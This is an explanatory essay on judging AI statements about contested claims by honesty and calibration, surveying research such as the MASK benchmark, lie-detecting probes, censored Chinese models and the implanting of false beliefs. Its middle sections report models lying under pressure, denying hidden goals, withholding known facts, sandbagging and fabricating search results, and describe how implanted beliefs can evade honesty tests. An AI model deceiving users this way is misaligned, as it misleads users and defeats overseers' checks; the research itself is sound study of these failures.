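# Judging AI by honesty and calibration instead of correctness on contested claims

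## The proposal and the censorship objection it answers

Truthfulness standards for AI are rules, so far mostly proposals, that would hold AI systems or their makers accountable for false statements the systems produce. These systems are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of their answers are easy to judge. Few people would object, for example, if an evaluator marked a chatbot wrong for giving the wrong year for the first moon landing. It is harder to judge contested claims, on which informed people disagree because the evidence is incomplete, experts are split, or the matter is politically disputed. Someone, perhaps a regulator, a court, a private certifier or a body that runs evaluations, has to decide whether an output on such a claim meets the standard.

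The censorship objection is that an arbiter with the power to penalise false AI statements can also penalise dissent, because it has to rely on its own view of what is true. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American advocacy groups, raised this objection in July 2026 to a draft policy on AI accuracy from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. They warned that a future Commission could use the same authority against what a model says about climate science, vaccine safety or American history. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also accused the FTC of making itself an arbiter of truth. Much of the legal case rests on the US Constitution's First Amendment, which restricts governments but not private certifiers. The worry still applies to them, because if every app store required a certifier's approval, that certifier could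 suppress a view about as well as an agency could.

Some proponents of truthfulness standards reply that, on a contested claim, the arbiter should judge whether the AI or its maker knowingly deceived, whether the confidence expressed was warranted, and whether the sources were disclosed. The arbiter would not compare the output with an approved answer, so an AI could take either side of a dispute, provided that it did not misreport its own view, overstate its case or hide its sources.

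### Correctness, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Under a correctness standard, an arbiter judges an output by whether it matches what the arbiter holds to be true. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI errors, similarly describes accuracy as consistency with a predetermined "ground truth" dataset, and distinguishes it from truth, about which philosophers have several rival theories. This ground truth is the set of answers against which an evaluator scores outputs, and the people who compile it can make mistakes.

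Truthfulness means saying only what is true, whatever one believes. Honesty means saying only what one believes, whether or not the belief is true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a long paper by researchers at Oxford and OpenAI that supplies much of the reply, wrote the difference out in logical form. For every statement S:

- a truthful AI states S only if S is true;
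- an honest AI states S only if it believes S;
- an undeluded AI believes S only if S is true.

An AI that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, while an honest AI with false beliefs will state falsehoods in good faith. An AI that believes nothing and says nothing counts as honest, undeluded and truthful, so a usable standard also has to reward informative answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the same definitions of honesty and truthfulness and points out that an AI with limited knowledge can always be honest but cannot always be truthful. However, the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, as quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), calls a model "truthful" when it sincerely asserts only what it believes, which Evans and colleagues call honesty.

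An AI is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often claims stated with that confidence prove true. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% confidence turn out true. Calibration can only be assessed over many claims, so an evaluator who wants to fault a single output for overconfidence also needs a calibration target, which is the confidence the evaluator says an AI should express on that claim or class of claims. The evaluator compares this target with the expressed confidence, which is the certainty the output conveys to a reader in numbers or words.

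The tests give different results for a sentence that Evans and colleagues use as an example of overconfidence: "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment." Suppose a chatbot states this without qualification or a source, while the model's internal probability for the claim is 65%. Suppose also that about 65% of the claims it holds at that probability prove true.

| Test | What the evaluator compares the sentence with | Result |
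|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The arbiter's answer | Passes or fails depending on which economists the arbiter trusts |
| Truthfulness | The world | Unknown while economists still disagree |
| Honesty | The model's own belief | Passes, if believing a claim means thinking it more likely true than false |
| Calibration | How often such claims prove true | Fails, because flat wording conveys near-certainty |
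| Source transparency | The sources on show | Fails, because there are none |

Suppose a chatbot writes that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, adds that many people read the evidence differently, and links the studies it relied on. The answer passes the tests of honesty, calibration and source transparency, but an arbiter convinced that minimum wages destroy jobs would still mark it wrong. This difference makes the proposal attractive as a reply to the censorship objection. Conversely, if the model internally assigned a high probability to heavy job losses but wrote the same answer to please a user who supports the policy, it would be dishonest even if the answer were true.

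The pass for honesty in the table depends on a narrow definition. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should hold AI to higher standards than people meet in practice, counts an output as dishonest when it distorts confidence to win approval. A chatbot that left out its doubts to sound more pleasing would be dishonest by that definition, so honesty and calibration overlap.

### Four kinds of contested claim

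The tests work better on some disputes than on others, and much of the disagreement about the reply arises because people have different disputes in mind.

Some claims are contested only because their outcomes are not yet known. Evans and colleagues give the example of the weather on a particular day next year. An evaluator can look up what the weather is usually like in that place, form an estimate, and compare it with the AI's. After that day, anyone can score both estimates.

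Experts disagree about other claims. Besides the minimum wage, Evans and colleagues mention how common life is in the universe. It is unclear how to make even a probabilistic guess on such questions, and there is no set date by which they will be resolved. Two people can confidently hold contradictory answers without either making an obvious error.

A claim can also be politically disputed even when the evidence for it is strong, as with evolution and intelligent design. An evaluator who requires an AI to express confidence in evolution takes a side in a political fight, but requiring heavy doubt would misrepresent the evidence. The climate and vaccine questions that Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF raised are largely of this kind, so their warning is a serious one.

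Finally, some disputes are about values or definitions. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume, so the dispute is about what the word means. Whether a minimum wage is fair depends on values, so there is no frequency of being right that a stated confidence could match. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out that moderate opinions are political positions too, so an evaluator can't solve the problem by favoring the middle. Whether god exists, another example in *Truthful AI*, is a similar case, because believers and unbelievers disagree about what would count as evidence.

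Real disputes mix these kinds of claims. An argument over the minimum wage usually contains a forecast, an expert disagreement about past data, a party-political dispute and a disagreement about fairness, sometimes in one paragraph. Whoever sorts a claim into a group decides much of how an AI may speak about it, because the AI may express doubt if the claim is labeled "experts disagree", whereas the label "politically disputed though the evidence is strong" implies that the doubters are wrong.

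### Where the reply comes from

Evans and colleagues mainly proposed a standard against negligent falsehoods, not the three tests. Negligent falsehoods are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI of the time could have recognised as such. The standard targets statements that are too likely to be false because nobody enforcing it knows everything that is false. It is limited to what an AI of the time could have recognised because it seems unfair to penalise an AI for something that no AI of its generation could have worked out.

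Evaluators would judge a statement in two steps. First, they would estimate how likely it is to be false, using all the evidence available, including any that emerged after the AI made it. A statement that is more likely true than false can still fail this step if its wording suggests far more certainty than it deserves. Second, they would ask whether an AI should have known better. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI that sells hats and claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the part known as UVB. The claim was negligent if nearly every other AI in the trade would have described the same hats more truthfully or admitted to not knowing. If there are no comparable systems, the evaluators could train a benchmark group of AIs to score statements for accuracy between 0 and 1, and find negligence only when their own score and the benchmark's both fall below a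 threshold. The evaluators would not consider the AI's reasons for making the statement. They would also ignore how capable the particular AI is, because a rule that excused weak systems would reward companies for deploying systems that seemed weak.

Even with its softening provisions, the proposal sets a correctness standard, because the outcome depends on what the arbiter estimates to be false. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a critique of the proposal, argues that "credibility" would be more accurate than "truthfulness" for most uses of the word in the debate. That label fits, because an evaluator measures how believable a statement is given the evidence the evaluator accepts.

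Evans and colleagues acknowledged the danger of censorship themselves, comparing a central institution that sets the standards for true speech to the "Ministry of Truth" in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They described how a political faction might appoint sympathetic judges to the body that rules on truth, and how the resulting bias could persist for a long time as later rulings relied on the early ones or on AI systems that had passed under them. For questions that evaluators do not know how to settle, they proposed penalising overconfident statements and allowing sufficiently unconfident ones. They suspected that an AI should be free to express "(almost) any opinion" if it attached a suitable caveat, meaning wording that lowers the confidence of a statement or reports that others disagree. They would see a ban on an opinion regardless of its caveats as a warning sign.

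The team offered this proposal tentatively. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, a public question-and-answer session soon after publication, Cotton-Barratt and Evans (2021) thought some regulation of AI falsehoods was plausible by default, but the team was not yet ready to push for any concrete rule.

The three-test reply departs from its source by putting honesty first. Evans and colleagues considered enforcing honesty but preferred truthfulness, because it is hard to establish what an arbitrary AI believes, and a developer who wanted an AI that could lie undetected might build one whose workings nobody could interpret. A product may also combine many AI systems with no clear boundary between them, so it can state a falsehood even though no identifiable part of it said anything it disbelieved. They compared this to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be untrue. They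 also worried that an honesty rule could reward an AI for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. They kept honesty as a useful extra check within certification.

That looks more reasonable now than it did in 2021. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that techniques for examining a model's internal workings can in some cases suggest what it "believes". Researchers can then distinguish dishonesty (asserting something against that belief) from incompetence (failing to form an accurate belief). The Claude constitution, as quoted in *Constitutional adapters*, calls for calibrated uncertainty and forbids false impressions created through selective emphasis or technically true statements. A leading developer has thus already adopted aims for its own models that are close to two of the three tests. *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences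 and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems* has the related aim of measuring a model's political preferences separately from its truth-seeking.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell also worry about AI falsehoods, but they accept an arbiter of truth and try to make it democratic. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, they propose a legal duty on developers to align their models with ground truth, worked out through open, democratic processes, and to draw on plural and representative sources.

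### The argument and the rejoinder

Put as an argument, the reply has three premises.

1. An evaluator can apply the three tests without deciding whether the contested claim is true.
2. The tests leave every view sayable.
3. The tests still catch the deception that matters.

Therefore the censorship objection fails.

The first two premises answer the objection. The third keeps that answer from being trivial, since having no standard at all would also censor nobody.

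The first premise is most convincing for knowing deception. *Position* describes honesty as auditable against an "internal referent", the model's own probabilities. An evaluator could put the minimum wage question to a chatbot in a dozen loaded phrasings and check whether its wording becomes more certain whenever the user seems to want certainty, while its internal probability stays at 65%. The evaluator needs no opinion about wages to do this. The same seems true of source transparency, at least while the only question is whether the chatbot shows its sources. Unwarranted confidence is harder to judge, because the evaluator needs either a record of outcomes, which exists for weather but not for the minimum wage, or a calibration target that someone has chosen.

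The caveat supports the second premise. Any view may appear if it is worded modestly enough, but a speaker who must always sound doubtful is at a disadvantage against an opponent who is allowed to sound certain.

As for the third, some of the cases that most alarmed Evans and colleagues involve no knowing deception. They describe an AI whose operator trains it to maximise clicks. It learns that certain statements get rewarded, some of which are false, and neither the operator nor the AI need be aware of this. They therefore defined an AI "lie" without reference to intent, as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth. A test for knowing deception misses such falsehoods. Wachter and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call "careless speech". It consists of subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers delivered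 in a confident tone, which they think pose a greater risk than obvious fabrications. Both problems have to be caught mainly by the test of expressed confidence, which is the test that most needs an arbiter's judgement on contested claims.

Critics can argue from this dependence that the arbiter's discretion has only moved. An arbiter who may no longer rule a claim false may still rule that nobody is entitled to more than 2% confidence in it, and requiring an AI to present a view as a remote possibility is nearly the same as requiring it to call the view false. The arbiter also decides how much confidence a form of words conveys. In an online discussion of *Truthful AI*, one commenter compared two rulings by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. It rated Donald Trump's statement that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot false, and Joe Biden's statement that people vaccinated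 against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you" half true. Read literally, both are universal claims with exceptions. The commenter thought PolitiFact had read Trump's statement strictly and Biden's loosely. A reply defended some difference in penalty, because "whatsoever" rules out the looser reading. Both positions are arguable, which helps the critics because it shows that two careful readers can disagree about how much certainty a short sentence expresses. The same commenter observed that people often disagree about whether a statement is controversial.

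Critics can cite the FTC's draft policy as a current example. Under its legal theory of deception, a company that steers its AI towards objectives users would not expect has probably misled them. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF still concluded that the policy would make the agency a judge of which outputs are accurate enough, so replacing the word "falsehood" with "deception" does not by itself satisfy objectors.

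A defender of the proposal can concede that discretion has moved and still claim a gain if that discretion is now smaller or easier to check. This is plausible for forecasts. If an arbiter says AI systems should give 70% to a class of predictions and only 40% of them come true, everyone can see that the arbiter was wrong. But when an arbiter sets the target for a disputed claim about vaccine safety or the minimum wage, there may never be an outcome to check it against.

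## Knowing deception: comparing what an AI says with what it believes

An evaluator can test for knowing deception without taking a position on the disputed claim by comparing two answers from the same model. For example, the evaluator asks a chatbot in neutral words whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and repeats the question until the answer looks settled. The evaluator then gives the chatbot a reason to answer differently, such as a request to write a press statement for a campaign group. If the answer reverses, the chatbot has stated something it does not believe.

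### The MASK benchmark

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into a standard test. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, complained that developers often present tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty, so a model can look more honest because it knows more. MASK has 1,500 examples, of which the team published 1,000 and held back 500 to see whether developers were tuning models to the public ones. Each example contains a proposition (such as a figure for the US poverty rate in 2020), the correct answer (in this case 11.4%), a "pressure prompt" that a person wrote to make lying useful, and neutral prompts that draw out the model's belief.

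The scoring has three steps:

1. The evaluator gives the model the pressure prompt and, separately, asks about the same proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, the evaluator adds two indirect questions to see whether the answers fit together.
2. A second language model acts as judge and records which answer each response commits to. "Some people say" commits to nothing, while "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as a clear commitment.
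3. A program compares the records. If the statement under pressure, S, differs from the belief, B, the model lied. If B differs from the correct answer, T, the model was inaccurate.

The honesty score is 1 − P(Lie), where P(Lie) is the share of examples on which the model lied. The score does not depend on the ground truth, T. A model that believes the poverty rate was 20%, and still says so under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time.

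Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%, the lowest of the ten rates they listed. Many of the other responses were evasive, and none of the models they charted was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly) but less honest (−0.60). In a LessWrong post also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the team was confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

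All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current chatbots lie. The finding that a model can be knowledgeable without being honest is likely to last longer than the ranking. Scale Labs runs a leaderboard on private examples, and others can repeat the test with Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a version that the UK government's AI evaluators host publicly and that lets users replace the judge models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers 18 Chinese, American and European models, describes dishonesty under pressure in nearly the same terms, as statements that contradict a model's internal beliefs. Because laboratories in rival countries accept this definition, it is useful for a standard that claims political neutrality.

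However, MASK leaves out the claims that the censorship objection is about, because it avoids subjective or widely debated propositions and keeps to verifiable facts. The formula would still work on a debated claim, since it does not use T, but the evaluator would struggle to obtain B. A chatbot that gives a 65% probability to a claim about the minimum wage would probably hedge when asked neutrally. The judge would then record no belief, and the program would not count anything the chatbot told the campaign group as a lie. To cover such claims, an evaluator would have to elicit a probability and decide how far it may move under pressure before the change counts as lying.

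The score also gives an evasive model the same credit as an honest one, as one reader of the LessWrong post pointed out. In the discussion under *The MASK Benchmark*, the team defended keeping every example in the main score, because dropping those where a model has no clear belief would mean comparing models on different questions. The team considered both methods valid.

### What counts as a model's belief

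The comparison fails if B is not a belief. Evans and colleagues expected a good method to ascribe beliefs that predict what a system does when it acts competently, and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. MASK relies mainly on consistency, and larger models pass its consistency checks more often. But consistency alone is weak evidence, because a model that has merely learned to repeat a slogan will also be consistent.

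A belief should also affect how a model answers other questions. In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to hold a hidden belief that its user is female. When a user asked for a French translation of sentences about a trip to the bakery, the model chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When a user asked directly about their gender, it denied having any information about it. The translation is good evidence of a belief because the request didn't ask for the model's view of the user's gender.

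Researchers can also look inside the model at its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers, usually using many true and false statements, until it can tell from the activations alone whether the model is processing a true statement or a false one. If a probe trained on simple facts also marks a political statement as false, the model probably represents that statement as false.

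Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a paper from the research group FAR.AI, accept any one of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a search the model has just run;
- the model says it once the evaluator removes a known pressure to say the opposite;
- the model performed well on training material that it could master only by taking the claim as true.

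MASK uses the second of these grounds. The last one requires someone to know what the developer trained the model on.

A harder problem is that one model can play many characters. If asked to play a flat-earther, it will say that the Earth is flat, and it is unclear whether it is lying or speaking sincerely in character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) stipulates that a model believes whatever its default assistant character says consistently in five samples when it has no incentive to lie. Under this definition, the flat-earth answer is a lie even if the user asked for the role. The paper justifies this on practical grounds, because the reader sees the same falsehood either way.

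Hollinsworth and colleagues found a case in which the choice of character changes the result. They trained a model to steer business customers towards renting chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with free users. Their probe separated false denials from honest ones almost perfectly when the model was talking to business customers, but caught only 2% of the denials it made to free users. They suggest that the character serving free users might "believe" that it has no such goal. A developer accused of deception could make the same defence, and an arbiter would have to decide which character's beliefs count. That decision gives the arbiter real power, but the arbiter can fix the default assistant as the reference for every topic in advance, without knowing which side of any dispute the rule will favour.

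### How well lie detectors work

Asking the same question twice works only if the evaluator can find a setting without pressure. A developer can train a model to deny something in every setting, so researchers have tried to detect lies directly.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors: a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning, a method that used the probabilities the tested model assigned to possible replies, and two probes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told the models to lie, the probes and the probability method had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On 13 models the researchers had trained to lie, those medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The detector that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had picked models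 whose written reasoning revealed their beliefs. They concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, although they may help as one tool among several.

They also describe a circular problem that any regulator will face. To show that a model secretly believes something, researchers must already have caught it lying in some setting, which is itself a form of lie detection. Every test set therefore consists of lies that someone could detect. Until researchers have done that check, they can't be sure they are testing lies. A model that has learned to call the sky green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may be producing the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models that others had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied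 about.

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on largely the same trained models, after training probes on about 153,000 transcripts. They report AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. It was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of eight models with hidden goals, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for one that deliberately did badly at maths. AUC is not comparable with balanced accuracy, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A simpler method, comparing the model's own odds of admitting and denying a lie, did about as well, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8% for one of their most elaborate probes.

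Even an accurate lie detector is hard to use for enforcement when lies are rare. At one setting, the probe in the Bird Labs experiment caught 94% of lies and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers. If an arbiter ran a detector that accurate on 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 were lies, it would flag 940 lies and 1,980 honest answers. About two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, so the arbiter could use them to choose which answers to investigate, but not to impose penalties.

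Probes can also learn to track something other than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models playing 15 characters who reject established facts, among them a medieval physician and a moon-landing denier. Many of eight earlier probes failed to identify the falsehoods. To find out why, the researchers built examples in which truth conflicted with some other feature. In one set, the instructions demanded an answer in square brackets, and the model answered "What is 7+6?" with either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the format, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that rates "[11]" as more truthful is tracking obedience to instructions. Every earlier probe failed at least one of three such tests, though the researchers' own new probe passed all three. Different types of deception may also need different detectors. In *One Probe Won't Catch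 Them All* (2026), researchers trained a probe for each of 16 types of deception, and the matching probe ranked among the top three for its own type in only eight cases.

This matters especially for contested claims, because researchers train and check lie detectors on undisputed ones. Von Klinski and colleagues excluded every question on which the default assistant disagreed with the accepted answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a study of what outside auditors need, labels a reply a lie when the model was told to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. The tests therefore still depend on correct answers, but only on matters like arithmetic and the shape of the Earth. An arbiter who applies such a detector to claims about the minimum wage assumes that the model represents a doubtful economic claim much as it represents a multiplication,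 and none of these experiments tests that assumption.

### Models that deny or withhold what they know

The most persuasive examples for the proposal come from language models made in China. Their developers train them to avoid or deny certain political facts, but the models often still contain those facts.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared what DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning with what it told the user. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked the model, in Mandarin, to comment on each. On 12 topics it returned an error or nothing. On another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the final answer contained none. Neither happened on 20 topics unrelated to China. The gaps were most common on legal institutions, politics and history, and absent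 on the environment and technology. Counting keywords is crude, since an answer can address a subject in other words, so the researchers also gave the same reasoning to a sister model and compared the two models' answers. DeepSeek-R1's answers tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested whether such models know what they leave out. They wrote 90 questions, with more than 1,500 relevant facts, on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, asked each question ten times, included 26% of the facts in its answers. After the researchers trained it further on examples of general honesty unrelated to these subjects, it included 73%, so it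 must already have known the extra facts. When the researchers showed censored models their own answers as if another system had written them, the models spotted the falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored American model did.

Results from probes support the same conclusion. Hollinsworth and colleagues put the same 90 questions to six Chinese models, using probes trained mostly on unrelated falsehoods. The probes separated truthful from deceptive answers with an AUC of at least 98% on every model but the smallest. The researchers counted only answers that an AI judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so including borderline answers would lower the figure.

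A critic could object that American companies' models determined what counted as true. Casademunt and colleagues drew their facts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and checked them with a Google model, and the judge in the probe experiment was an Anthropic model. The criticism is fair for some of the numbers. Casademunt and colleagues report "honesty scores" below 30% for three larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, but those scores rate factual accuracy and completeness, so they measure correctness. They also chose the questions because a Qwen3 model did badly on them, so the rates don't show how often Chinese models mislead users in general.

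The gap between 26% and 73% is much harder to dismiss, because it comes from comparing a model with itself. The retraining data did not mention China, and the retrained version agrees with both the model's own verdicts on its answers and probes trained on other material. This suggests that the retraining did not simply teach the model to imitate a Western critic, as someone defending the developer might say, since it would be odd for an imitation to show up in all three results. An evaluator who held no view on what happened in Tiananmen Square could still conclude that the model says one thing and represents another. The same method would also detect deception in an American model trained to deny something embarrassing to Washington.

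This success is limited because an honesty standard forbids insincere statements but not silence. A refusal doesn't violate it, and an answer that changes the subject may not either. MASK excludes lies of omission for this reason. Yet censorship works largely by omission, and a rule against omission would have to specify which facts an answer about Xinjiang must include. Whoever chose those facts would have much the same power as an arbiter of correctness.

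The other limit is that these models fail the honesty test because their censorship is incomplete. If a developer had removed every account of the Tiananmen killings from the training data, the model would not know about them. It would deny them sincerely, whether or not it was under pressure, and pass the test.

### Making a model believe the falsehood

Evans and colleagues foresaw this loophole and called it "strategic delusion". If training rewards an AI both for honesty and for making a certain false statement, the AI can get both rewards by believing the statement. A developer could also cause such delusion on purpose, which would be especially easy if the system's beliefs could be changed on demand. Evans and colleagues thought deliberate delusion might do more harm, since the developer could choose false beliefs that mislead users but cause the system few problems.

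Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) have since shown in *Believe It or Not* that developers can implant beliefs in a model. They did this for safety research, where controlling what a model believes can be useful. In their method, synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and papers that treat a false claim as established. The researchers then train the target model further on these documents. In the main experiments, they trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

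They tested the depth of each belief in three ways, illustrated here using one of their false claims, that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

- **Use in other tasks.** They asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked whether the wrong temperature affected the results.
- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against it over four turns.
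- **Internal representation.** They used probes to see whether the model's activations treated the claim like things it really knew.

Most of the implanted beliefs passed the first two tests. The model often defended them in debate and tried to persuade its opponent. In a separate experiment with a reasoning model, longer thinking made almost no difference. Simply telling a model the false claim in a prompt produced a belief that the model gave up when challenged.

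How deep an implanted belief went depended on how plausible it was. A model implanted with the belief that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when researchers asked the model to criticise a text containing it. Probes designed to separate implanted falsehoods from truths caught most of the implausible ones. They missed every invented event dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of five false versions of earlier events. One of those five was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022.

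This is a problem for an honesty standard on contested claims. Informed people disagree about these claims, so neither side's position is absurd in the way that inverse cube gravity is. If plausible falsehoods are the easiest to implant and the hardest to detect, strategic delusion should work best on the disputes the proposal was designed for. However, Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, and an economic doctrine might be harder to instil because it consists of many connected claims and values. They also implanted the beliefs deliberately, so their experiments show that a developer could produce a deluded model, but not that a model under pressure to be both honest and wrong would become deluded by itself.

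Changing beliefs on demand has also become more realistic. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to act on any claim placed in a special field of its prompt. On simple questions, the model acted on a new false claim without mentioning its source 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 false facts and 86% after 10,000. Inside the model, words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced no more for these claims than for true ones. The beliefs were weaker than those from separate training on each claim, especially when a user pushed back. The work also covered only small models, which may resist less than stronger ones. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the field, but they warn that this may have taught it to leave out the source without believing the claim any more deeply.

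Suppose a company writes "this supplement has no side effects" in the hidden field of such a system. The evaluator asks a neutral question, then applies pressure, and gets the same answer both times. S equals B, so under MASK the product passes as honest. An evaluator who could read the whole prompt would find the planted claim, but not if the company had instilled it through ordinary training instead.

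An arbiter who wants to close the loophole therefore has to examine the training data, which is difficult to do without judging what is true. Suppose a developer trained its chatbot on 40,000 synthetic articles claiming that minimum wages don't reduce employment. The arbiter might call this an implanted belief. The developer would answer that the articles correct an error common on the web, and that every language model gets its beliefs from documents that somebody selected. The technique looks the same in both cases, and Slocum and colleagues used it to implant true facts as a control. The arbiter can't distinguish indoctrination from education without a view on minimum wages, or at least on what a fair sample of the evidence would look like.

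The arbiter could avoid this by banning all synthetic documents, or requiring developers to disclose them, whatever the documents claim. Disclosure seems worthwhile, and it doesn't require the arbiter to settle any dispute. The drawback of a ban is that it would also rule out synthetic documents that teach models true things. Neither rule would stop a developer from choosing real articles that all lean one way.

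### What the developer knew

The proposal also covers an AI's maker, and strategic delusion is much less of a problem there. A company that trains a model to believe something the company itself thinks is false is knowingly deceiving users, even if the model is sincere. This is the sincere spokesperson case that Evans and colleagues described. The evaluator compares the model's statement with the company's own view, and still doesn't have to decide who is right.

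A model can also be dishonest when its developer is not. A chatbot may flatter users by telling them things it represents as false, without anyone at the company having noticed or wanted this. Once somebody reports the problem, the developer may be dishonest too. If the company and its model both believe that minimum wages don't eliminate any jobs, neither is lying, even if most economists would disagree.

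Evidence of what a developer knew would come mostly from its own files.

Instructions are the most direct kind of evidence. They include the hidden prompt that the company gives the model, the guidelines for people who write or rate training examples, and the orders for synthetic documents. Sutradhar and Roger's project, for example, stored every false fact next to its true counterpart, and a final editing step removed hedging and any allusion to the truth from the documents. This is good practice in open research, but if a court found the same files at a company selling a chatbot, it would need little further proof that the company knew the claims were false.

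Training records can show what a developer rewarded. Sutradhar and Roger, in the second stage of their work, gave the model a point only if it acted as though the false fact were true and never named its source. A commercial developer with a rule like that could not claim the behaviour was an accident. It also helps to compare successive versions of a model. If an early version described the Tiananmen killings accurately and a later one denied them, the records of the training in between should show what changed and who approved it.

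Developers do find dishonesty through internal tests, which show what a company learned before release. Casademunt and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes an early version making up search results that it knew the user could not check. A company that found such behaviour, released the model unchanged and advertised it as honest would have difficulty defending itself. The FTC's theory of deception also concerns the company's conduct, not the model's beliefs.

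Outsiders rarely have any of this evidence. Qiu and colleagues could read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning only because DeepSeek exposes it, and probes require access to a model's activations. An arbiter of developer honesty would need the power to demand documents, which courts and some regulators have. A private certifier could instead make disclosure a condition of its approval. Companies also don't hold beliefs the way a person does. A company's economists may disagree with each other about a contested claim, so one sceptical email does not prove that the company knew its chatbot was wrong.

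A rule that punishes companies for what they know also gives them a reason to avoid finding out. A developer that never tests its chatbot on the minimum wage has no damaging results to disclose. The familiar legal remedy is to ask what the company should have known. But on a contested claim, an arbiter would have to decide that the chatbot was wrong before deciding that the developer should have known it.

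## Calibration: how expressed confidence is scored

A sincere chatbot can still be far too confident. If its developer has trained it to believe that minimum wages never cause anyone to lose a job, it passes the honesty test when it says so without qualification. The calibration test is meant to catch this overconfidence.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

An AI is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p it uses, a fraction p of the claims it rates at p are true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech take this definition from the statistician A. P. Dawid in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They contrast it with a weaker one, which only requires a weather forecaster's average forecast to match the overall share of rainy days. If half of all days are wet, a forecaster could meet the weaker definition by giving a 90% chance of rain before every dry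 day and 10% before every wet one.

An AI seldom repeats exactly the same probability often enough to check it, so evaluators sort claims into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |pₖ − fₖ|

Here n is the number of claims, nₖ is the number in bin k, pₖ is the average confidence in that bin and fₖ is the fraction of its claims that are true. An ECE of 0.10 means stated confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. The result depends on the bins. Suppose an AI gives 90% to some claims and 10% to an equal number of others, and half of each group is true. With ten bins its ECE is 0.4, but with a single bin it is zero because the errors cancel.

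The Brier score needs no bins. The evaluator takes the difference between each stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), squares it, and averages the squares:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

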